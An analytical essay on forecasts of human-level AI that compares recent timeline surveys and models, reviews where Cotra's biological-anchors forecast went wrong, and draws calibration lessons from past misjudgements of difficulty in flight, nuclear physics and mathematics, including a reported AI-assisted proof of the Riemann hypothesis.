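In November, Lifland and colleagues all expected a Superhuman AI Researcher to arrive in 2027. They define this as AI so good that a company would rather have it and no human researchers than the best human researchers and no AI. They assumed that nobody would deliberately slow progress by much. Three months earlier, Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of the group, had given a 50% chance of reaching that point before 2029.

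The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports an April and May survey on when most of its panel would agree that AGI exists. To count, the AGI must be on sale at no more than five times the cost of human labour and must beat a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their useful non-physical tasks. The median expert gave an 80% chance of agreement before 2100 and, if it happens by then, a median date of 2050. Superforecasters, people with a strong record in forecasting competitions, gave a median of 2047.

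Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees that forecasts should move earlier, but worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as expected rather than possible. Unlike the AI Futures Project, he puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 a little below 50%. He recommends plans that would work whether or not it arrives that soon. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher on the board of OpenAI's foundation, puts the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if the current pace continues. HeadTopics reports that he bases this partly on METR's estimate and partly on the hundreds of mathematical results that AI produced in about a month. Proofs are among the easiest kinds of research to check, so both pieces of evidence may overstate progress on work that is harder to check.

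| Forecast | Event | Condition | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | No substantial deliberate slowdown | Likely in 2027 |
| Zvi, November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | None stated for 2027 | A little under 50% in 2027 |
| Christiano, November 2026 | Superintelligence able to overthrow a government | Current pace continues | About 33% within a year |
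| Forecasting Research Institute, April–May 2026 | Most of the panel agrees AGI exists | It happens before 2100 | Median 2050 |

The condition in the panel's forecast makes its dates look earlier than they are. The experts gave a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065, but only in the 80% of cases where agreement comes before 2100. Multiplying by 0.8 gives roughly 20%, 40% and 60%, which puts the overall median in the late 2050s. (This is approximate, since medians from different questions don't combine exactly.)

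The forecasts also differ because they use different definitions. An AI could replace a company's researchers before it was good at law or management, and before it was cheap enough to sell. The panel would then have to notice and agree. These steps could take several years, but they don't easily account for a gap of more than twenty years.

The two-route calculation can reproduce most of the gap. Someone who is 90% sure that scaling suffices, thinks two orders of magnitude are left, and expects AI research to raise growth to 1.2 orders of magnitude a year would give a 54% chance of success within a year. These inputs are invented, but they lead to roughly the same conclusion as the AI Futures Project's.

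The example comes close to the panel's dates if six orders of magnitude remain instead of three, and if a new approach has a 2% chance of being found each year and takes ten years to develop. The one third for scaling and the growth in effort stay the same.

| By | Panel, without the condition | Two-route calculation |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 20% | 19% |
| 2050 | 40% | 38% |
| 2065 | 60% | 60% |
| 2100 | 80% | 82% |

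Other inputs would fit equally well, so the experts may not have reasoned this way. But the close match shows that someone can accept rapid growth in computation over the next few years and still expect human-level AI around the middle of the century. The panel's other answers are consistent with this. The median expert expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2030, twenty years before the median date for AGI.

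Forecasts can also change because of a new estimate of either the distance or the speed. The November update was mainly about speed, while the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026) changed both. It moved Kokotajlo's median for a fully automated programmer from late 2029 to mid-2028. He had decided that AI would need to handle tasks that take a person one year, not three. He had also cut his estimate of the doubling time for the length of tasks AI can handle, from 5.5 months to 4. The shorter distance alone saves 1.6 doublings, or about six months at the new speed.

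In August, the AI Futures Project became somewhat more confident because three methods gave similar dates. One extrapolated coding uplift, one the length of tasks AI can do, and one the revenue of the leading AI company. But the same people chose the inputs for all three, and they acknowledge that they may have unknowingly favoured their existing views. Halstead allowed for unknown errors by lowering the model's probability of a fully automated programmer by January 2030 from 70% to 60%, and by January 2035 from nearly 90% to 80%.

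The next two years should help settle the disagreement, if forecasters first agree on a single milestone. The optimistic inputs above give a 90% chance of success within two years, and the inputs that match the panel give 7%. Success would favour the optimistic inputs by about 13 to 1, and failure would favour the others by about 9 to 1. A deliberate slowdown would make failure much less informative, because effort wouldn't have grown as the optimists assumed.

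## Checking past judgements of difficulty

Forecasters of human-level AI disagree by more than twenty years, partly because they disagree about how much work is left. People have made similar judgements about aircraft, nuclear power and mathematical conjectures, and in many of those cases we now know how much work was left. That record can help a forecaster decide how much to trust the feeling that something is close or far away.

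### What Wright and Fermi expected

In 2017 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher who co-founded MIRI, argued against waiting for a clear sign that human-level AI is near before preparing for it. He thinks a discovery two years away usually looks the same as one fifty years away, because in both cases people don't see how to do it. One of his examples is Wilbur Wright, who told his brother in 1901 that flight was fifty years off and flew in 1903. Another is the physicist Enrico Fermi, who by Yudkowsky's account was 90% confident in 1939 that uranium couldn't sustain a chain reaction, three years before he oversaw the first one.

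The Wright story holds up, although the number varies. Wilbur told it himself in a speech to the Aéro-Club de France in November 1908, giving the figure as fifty years. In later testimony for a patent case, he said he had predicted that people wouldn't fly within his lifetime. Orville remembered him saying a thousand years. All these versions date from after the brothers had succeeded, and they describe Wilbur's mood after a bad season in which the glider produced about a third of the lift they had calculated. His pessimism fitted the data he had then. That autumn the brothers built a wind tunnel, discovered that one of the published figures they had relied on was badly wrong, and within a few months had replaced the old data with their own measurements.

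The Fermi story comes from the reminiscences of the physicist Leo Szilard, who wanted Fermi to take the danger of a chain reaction seriously. Fermi called it a remote possibility. When their colleague Isidor Rabi asked what he meant by remote, Fermi said 10%, and Rabi replied that 10% isn't remote if people may die of it. Yudkowsky reports the same probability, but a 10% forecast is hardly a mistake just because the event happens, since about one in ten such events should. Fermi also didn't hold this view for long. By March 1939, two teams at Columbia University, one of them his, had found that splitting uranium releases extra neutrons, which a chain reaction needs. The first reactor ran in December 1942, nearly four years after the conversation. Yudkowsky also remembered a 1940 estimate of "fifty years" from Fermi, but had lost the reference.

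### Forecasts that were too early

Experts who expected success too soon are just as easy to find. In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, and his colleague Allen Newell predicted that a computer would become world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. In 1965 Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do.

Fusion power is the usual example outside AI. In 1955 Homi Bhabha, who chaired the first United Nations conference on the peaceful uses of atomic energy, predicted that people would find a way to control fusion within two decades. In 2022 an American laboratory got more energy out of a fusion reaction than its lasers had delivered to the fuel, but the lasers had drawn about a hundred times the reaction's output from the electricity grid. Some later fusion forecasts were conditional. A 1976 American government plan gave a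 different date for each level of funding and projected that the lowest level would never produce a demonstration reactor. Actual funding fell below even that level. The plan may also have been too optimistic about the physics, but the lack of a demonstration reactor doesn't show that, because the program never received the funding the plan's dates assumed.

We can't calculate an error rate from these stories, because nobody knows how many similar forecasts turned out to be right. Suppose ten technologies arrived within five years of experts saying they were "at least fifty years" away. Those ten failures would be 1% of the forecasts if experts had said this about 1,000 technologies, but half of them if they had said it about only twenty.

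Yudkowsky accepts that people who said a technology was "fifty years" away were often right, but he claims they would have said so even if it had been close. Testing this claim also requires counting how often experts say "fifty years" in each case. If they say it 90% of the time when a technology really is that far off and 60% of the time when it is close (invented figures), hearing it should multiply the odds of a distant date by 1.5, so it would still be weak evidence.

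A predicted date can also keep receding without the forecaster having made a mistake. Someone who thinks human-level AI has a constant 5% chance of arriving each year should expect to wait another twenty years, however long they have already waited. But a long wait can still be evidence that the assumed rate was too high. If Simon's twenty years had been the average wait under a constant annual chance, the probability of reaching 2025 without success would have been only about 5%.

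### What happens when someone counts

*How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To* (2012), by Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala, is the best-known attempt to count past predictions about AI. Of the 257 predictions MIRI had collected, 95 gave a date for human-level AI. More than a third of these dates fell between 15 and 25 years after the prediction. Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts and non-experts gave much the same dates. Many people took this to mean that expertise in AI doesn't help in predicting when human-level AI will arrive.

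That second result came from a spreadsheet error. In 2016 Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a group that studies AI forecasts, noticed that the published data didn't divide people into experts and non-experts. Armstrong and Sotala had used a column that recorded how each person arrived at their prediction, and they agreed that this was a mistake. The error doesn't affect the clustering around twenty years. But the predictions came from whatever books and articles the collectors found, and people who expect AI in 200 years are less likely to write about it.

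Surveys avoid this problem by asking everybody in a group the same question, but the answers depend heavily on the wording. AI Impacts ran a survey in 2016 that 352 researchers answered, about a fifth of those it contacted. One group estimated when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and its combined forecast gave a 50% chance of this within about 45 years. Another group estimated when machines would be able to do the same for every occupation, and its forecast gave a 50% chance within about 120 years. An occupation consists of tasks, so the second date should be no later than the first. Respondents were told to consider whether automation would be feasible, not whether anyone would adopt it, so slow adoption doesn't explain the gap unless many respondents ignored the instruction.

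The order of the questions may explain part of the difference. The second group first gave dates for four specific jobs, then for a job they expected to be among the last automated. After giving a late date for that job, they could hardly give an earlier one for all jobs. It isn't clear which group gave the better answer, because thinking about hard cases may have corrected careless optimism or anchored people on a date they had just guessed.

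The answers also change quickly. Between the 2022 survey and the 2023 one, which had 2,778 respondents, the date for tasks moved from 2060 to 2047, and the date for occupations from 2164 to 2116. Language models improved a lot in that year, but a well-founded estimate of the remaining work shouldn't shrink by 48 years because of one year's progress.

None of these surveys can show whether the long-range dates are right. Shorter-range forecasts can be checked, and the Forecasting Research Institute has checked some from a tournament it ran in 2022 with 80 experts and 89 superforecasters. Among other things, the participants forecast AI's scores by mid-2025 on the benchmarks MATH (competition problems), MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). They also forecast when AI would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which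 it did in July 2025. The table shows the probabilities they gave to the actual results.

| Result by mid-2025 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 21% | 9% |
| Score on MMLU | 25% | 7% |
| Score on QuALITY | 44% | 20% |
| Gold standard at the Olympiad | 9% | 2% |

The four questions were not independent, because the same few advances in language models raised all four scores. Multiplying the superforecasters' four probabilities, which gives about 1 in 40,000, therefore exaggerates how badly they did. The participants made something closer to one large mistake than four separate ones. The experts' mistake was smaller than the superforecasters', which is some evidence that knowing the field helped.

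The benchmarks also measure well-defined, easily graded tasks, on which AI has improved fastest. Someone who underestimated progress on MATH didn't necessarily underestimate progress towards human-level AI. The institute found no clear relation between people's accuracy on the tournament's short-term questions and their views on whether AI might destroy humanity, so these scores don't establish whose long-range opinions to trust.

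### Biological anchors

The most useful forecast to check in detail is Ajeya Cotra's, because she wrote down every input. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, Open Philanthropy asked Cotra, one of its researchers, in 2020 for a report on when human-level AI would arrive. She forecast "transformative" AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. People often treat her dates as dates for human-level AI, though the two aren't quite the same.

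Cotra estimated how much computation would be needed to train human-level AI and how quickly the largest affordable training run would grow, then calculated when training runs would be large enough. Since nobody knew how much computation was needed, she took several guesses from biology and gave each a weight.

| Anchor | What it assumes training would take | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | The computation one brain performs from birth to adulthood | 5% |
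| Neural network, short horizon | Training a brain-sized network on tasks that last seconds | 20% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | The same, for tasks between those two lengths | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | The same, for tasks that last up to years | 15% |
| Genome | Training a network with about as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 10% |
| Evolution | The computation of all nervous systems since animals first had them | 10% |
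| None of these | More than any anchor suggests | 10% |

The horizon is how long a system has to act before it gets feedback on whether it did well. Longer horizons make each training example require more computation. The resulting distribution for the required computation was very wide, much like the log-uniform prior but with a hump in the middle.

In 2023 Davidson published a version of the forecast in which AI speeds up its own development, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043.

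### Which inputs were wrong

Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, published in February 2026, compares the inputs with what happened. It relies on a 2025 review by John Crox, who used Epoch AI's data for 2020 to 2025. The figures below are yearly multiples, so 3 means a quantity triples each year. The 2.8 comes from dividing the two figures around it and isn't in the review.

| Input | Cotra and Davidson | Epoch AI's data |
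|---|---|---|
| Efficiency gains from better algorithms | 1.3 | 3.0 |
| Computation in the largest training runs | 2.8 | 3.6 |
| Effective computation (the two multiplied) | 3.6 | 10.7 |

Cotra and Davidson were close on how much companies would spend and how fast chips would get cheaper. They did not account for training runs getting longer. But about three quarters of the total error, measured on a logarithmic scale, came from their forecasts of algorithmic progress.

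Cotra had based that input mainly on a study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, which found that the computation image-recognition networks needed to match AlexNet had fallen 44-fold in seven years, halving every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because researchers can't directly optimise something they have never trained. She wrote that she had "done very little research into algorithmic progress trends" and had spent less time on them than on any other main input. Matching AlexNet had become an easy task, and later research found that efficiency improves much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, where researchers have already made most of the simple gains.

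The assumed growth rate mattered more than the strange-looking anchors. The review describes a gap of about twelve orders of magnitude in computation. Closing it takes 22 years at a steady 3.6-fold growth a year, and less than 12 years at 10.7-fold. (The real model let growth slow down later, so its date was further off.) By contrast, if the required computation were ten times larger than Cotra thought, closing the gap would take less than two years longer at the slower rate. According to the review, the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancelled out, and keeping only the most plausible one would barely have changed the forecast.

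So Cotra put most of her uncertainty into the distance and hardly any into the speed, where the error was. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, had warned that the model was overconfident because it treated inputs such as algorithmic progress as single values rather than ranges. The model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the current median forecast.

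### What the reviews can and can't conclude

Davidson's model gave a date of 2030 when Crox put in Epoch AI's figures. Astral Codex Ten treats this as a partial vindication, since correcting one or two inputs produces a date that "matches the current vibes".

The review establishes that an input to Cotra's forecast was wrong, but not that her date was. Nobody can yet score a forecast of the 2050s, and current forecasters' impressions are no substitute for the outcome. These forecasters rely on much of the same data on computation as the corrected model, so their agreement with it isn't independent confirmation. The experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel still have a median near Cotra's original date. If they are right, her date will look good despite her mistaken growth rates, because she will also have underestimated how far there was to go.

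Yudkowsky had attacked the method itself, because he didn't trust the anchors and expected some new approach to make the calculation irrelevant. He also argued that people would keep looking for such an approach, so success would come early if deep learning worked quickly or if somebody found a better approach first. Astral Codex Ten judges that no such approach has appeared so far, although Yudkowsky's reasons for expecting an earlier date were sound. The blogger Nostalgebraist objected that an elaborate model can depend almost entirely on one or two guesses. He thought the important one was Moore's Law, but mentioned in passing that the forecast for algorithms was based on a single paper.

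In *Biological Anchors external review*, Lin explains that repeating evolution's computation might not be enough to repeat its results, because a search also needs a set of possible designs that contains a good one and can be searched efficiently. Nobody knows how to specify such a set, so the evolution anchor may not be a safe upper limit on the computation needed.

Another objection is that Cotra may have started from her conclusion. A reader at Astral Codex Ten suggested that social pressure favoured a respectable-sounding date, and that if one input had been higher, she might have adjusted another to compensate. Scott Alexander replied that she had little freedom on algorithms, because only one usable study existed. The arithmetic supports him on that input. If she had used the study's rate without slowing it down, the twelve orders of magnitude would have taken 18 years instead of 22,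 which is still far from 12. But the reader pointed out that Cotra later shortened her timeline to 2040 by changing about five other things, mostly after more thought and conversation rather than because of new events. The model could therefore have given other answers, but this doesn't show that anyone adjusted it to reach a preferred date, and evidence of that would be very hard to find.

### Mathematics as a test

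Mathematics is a good place to check judgements of difficulty, because mathematicians name problems long before anyone solves them and can usually agree on whether a proof is correct.

In a classic example of misjudged difficulty, David Hilbert, perhaps the most influential mathematician of his time, ranked three unsolved problems in exactly the wrong order. The number theorist Carl Ludwig Siegel remembered him doing so in a lecture around 1920. Hilbert hoped to live to see a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers, and thought the youngest people in the room might see a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. But he said none of them would live to see a proof that 2 to the power of √2 is transcendental, meaning that it isn't a solution of any polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients. Mathematicians proved this last one by 1930 and Fermat's Last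 Theorem in the 1990s, but the Riemann hypothesis is still unproved.

The story comes from Siegel's memory and a 1970 biography. It also fits badly with another famous remark attributed to Hilbert. Xataka's *Han resuelto la conjetura de Riemann* repeats the tradition that Hilbert, if he came back to life after 500 years, would first want to know whether anyone had solved the Riemann problem. He may have made both remarks at different times. We can't tell from either one how often leading mathematicians rank problems correctly.

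A larger sample comes from the roughly 1,000 questions that the mathematician Paul Erdős left behind. Thomas Bloom lists them on a website, where "open" means only that he doesn't know of a solution. In late 2025, Harmonic's AI system proved a version of problem 124, which had been open for nearly thirty years. According to 聯合新聞網's *AI首次獨立破解30年數學懸案* (2025), Bloom called the solution relatively easy and short, and said it might already have been in the training data. The mathematician Terence Tao described such results as low-hanging fruit among a long tail of problems.

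In January 2026 Tony Feng and colleagues reported a more systematic test. They ran a system based on Google's Gemini on 700 of the problems that Bloom's site listed as open. Of the 200 candidate answers that experts could clearly grade, 137 were wrong and 50 were correct only under a reading of the question that missed its point. The other 13 were useful, and for eight of those the system had found an already published solution. Feng and colleagues concluded that these problems had stayed open because they were obscure rather than difficult.

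The time a problem has gone unsolved is therefore a poor measure of its difficulty unless we also know how hard people tried. A problem can stay open for thirty years and receive only three afternoons of work. This supports measuring difficulty in effort rather than years, but effort is hard to measure in practice because nobody records those afternoons. By contrast, recent attempts at human-level AI have failed despite enormous effort.

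### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had developed with the company's AI model, Claude. The proof is about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every logical step. The next day, the Lean Focused Research Organization and the Mathlib Initiative, which maintain Lean and its mathematical library, issued a joint announcement. It certifies that both the statement and the proof are correct, after checks with several independent programs, as quoted in Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

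Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that the independent programs matter because a checker can have bugs, but different programs are unlikely to share the same one. Checking the statement matters too, because a correct proof of a slightly different theorem would not prove the intended one. Alpöge also claims a more general result, but International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes the certificate as covering the classical hypothesis.

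It is reasonable to treat the classical hypothesis as proved, although nobody fully understands the proof yet, including Alpöge. The Clay Mathematics Institute hasn't awarded its million-dollar prize for a solution. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) lists the prize's conditions, which include a suitable publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians, so the delay isn't a sign that anyone has found an error.

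Most people who had put a date or a probability on this expected it to take longer. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* reports that Tao had recently speculated about an AI-assisted proof in 2050. The Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating says in Hindustan Times' *AI may have solved the most important problem in mathematics* that he never expected to see even a weaker version proved in his lifetime. OpenAI announced a proof of that version in October. Superforecasters had given a 10% chance that anyone would solve another of the Clay Institute's problems by the end of the year.

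Some of these misses are worse than others. The superforecasters' question was about another problem, presumably after OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem in September, so they were giving a 10% chance to a solution within a few months. That was a bold forecast for problems that had mostly stood for decades. Tao was also right about the general direction. In Live Science's *AI is solving 'impossible' math problems*, he said AI would sweep through thousands of conjectures within a few years and that a few of them might be quite high-profile.

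Tao had said in March that a proof would probably need a new kind of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. Early readings suggest that Alpöge's proof draws on an enormous amount of existing number theory. If so, part of the difficulty may have been combining more known material than any one person can master. That would be much less of an obstacle for Claude than for people, and the experts had judged the difficulty by watching people try. It is too early to be sure, because nobody fully understands the proof and it may contain a new idea that has not been noticed.

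The example is a reason not to estimate the remaining work as if it will be done with today's tools. Yudkowsky made this argument about AI in 2017, when he noted that a student could do in a week what the whole field had barely managed five years earlier. But mathematics suits AI unusually well, because Lean can check every attempt. *Understanding AI* suggests that AI might solve the hardest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding.

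### What a forecaster should change

The record justifies wider ranges, especially for inputs that seem too routine to need one. Suppose the forecaster in the biological anchors calculation had allowed effective computation to grow anywhere from 2.5-fold to 12-fold a year. The twelve orders of magnitude would then take between 11 and 30 years, and the range would have included what happened. In the invented example, the funder gave scaling a 20% chance of success by year 3, assuming that effort grows by 0.6 orders of magnitude a year. The funder should also report that the chance is 10% if growth is 0.3 and 33% if it is 1.0.

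Forecasters have recently expected AI progress to be slower than it was, which also justifies moving dates modestly earlier for benchmarks and other work that a computer can check. The case for doing this with human-level AI is weaker, because the recent errors share a cause and mostly concern checkable work, while Simon's generation predicted dates that were too early. Suppose a forecaster's model gives an early date an 8% chance, but she thinks there is a one in four chance that a key input is badly wrong, in which case the date would have a 50% chance. She should then say about 19% (these figures are also invented). This adjustment raises the probability of an early date considerably without making it the main forecast.

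A forecaster should also give dates for several definitions of the target, such as AI that can do every task at a computer, AI that can do every occupation, and AI that people can buy for less than a worker's wage. Comparing the dates exposes contradictions like the one in the 2016 survey, where no respondent was asked both questions. If the dates for two nearly identical definitions are decades apart, the forecaster doesn't have a settled view on either and should widen both ranges.

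The last change is to name observations in advance. Yudkowsky once asked a panel of leading AI researchers, most of whom agreed that human-level AI was very far off, for the least impressive thing they were confident AI couldn't do within two years. After a silence, two answered. One said a robot wouldn't be able to empty a dishwasher without breaking anything. The other said no system would score 80 or 90% on Winograd schemas, which are sentences that take common sense to tell what a pronoun refers to. The best systems still scored below 80% when the two years ended, around the end of 2018, but one reached 90% by the middle of 2019. The Winograd forecast was correct, but it would have been a mistake to infer from it that such scores were far off.

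The funder could ask the team for twenty such claims, each with 90% confidence. If the team is well calibrated and the claims are independent, about two should fail, and there is only a 4% chance that five or more will. Five failures would be a good reason to distrust the team's confidence, unless one advance caused all of them. The team should also write down beforehand how each claim's failure would change its forecast. If no result would change the forecast date, either the team chose the wrong claims or the date doesn't depend on evidence.
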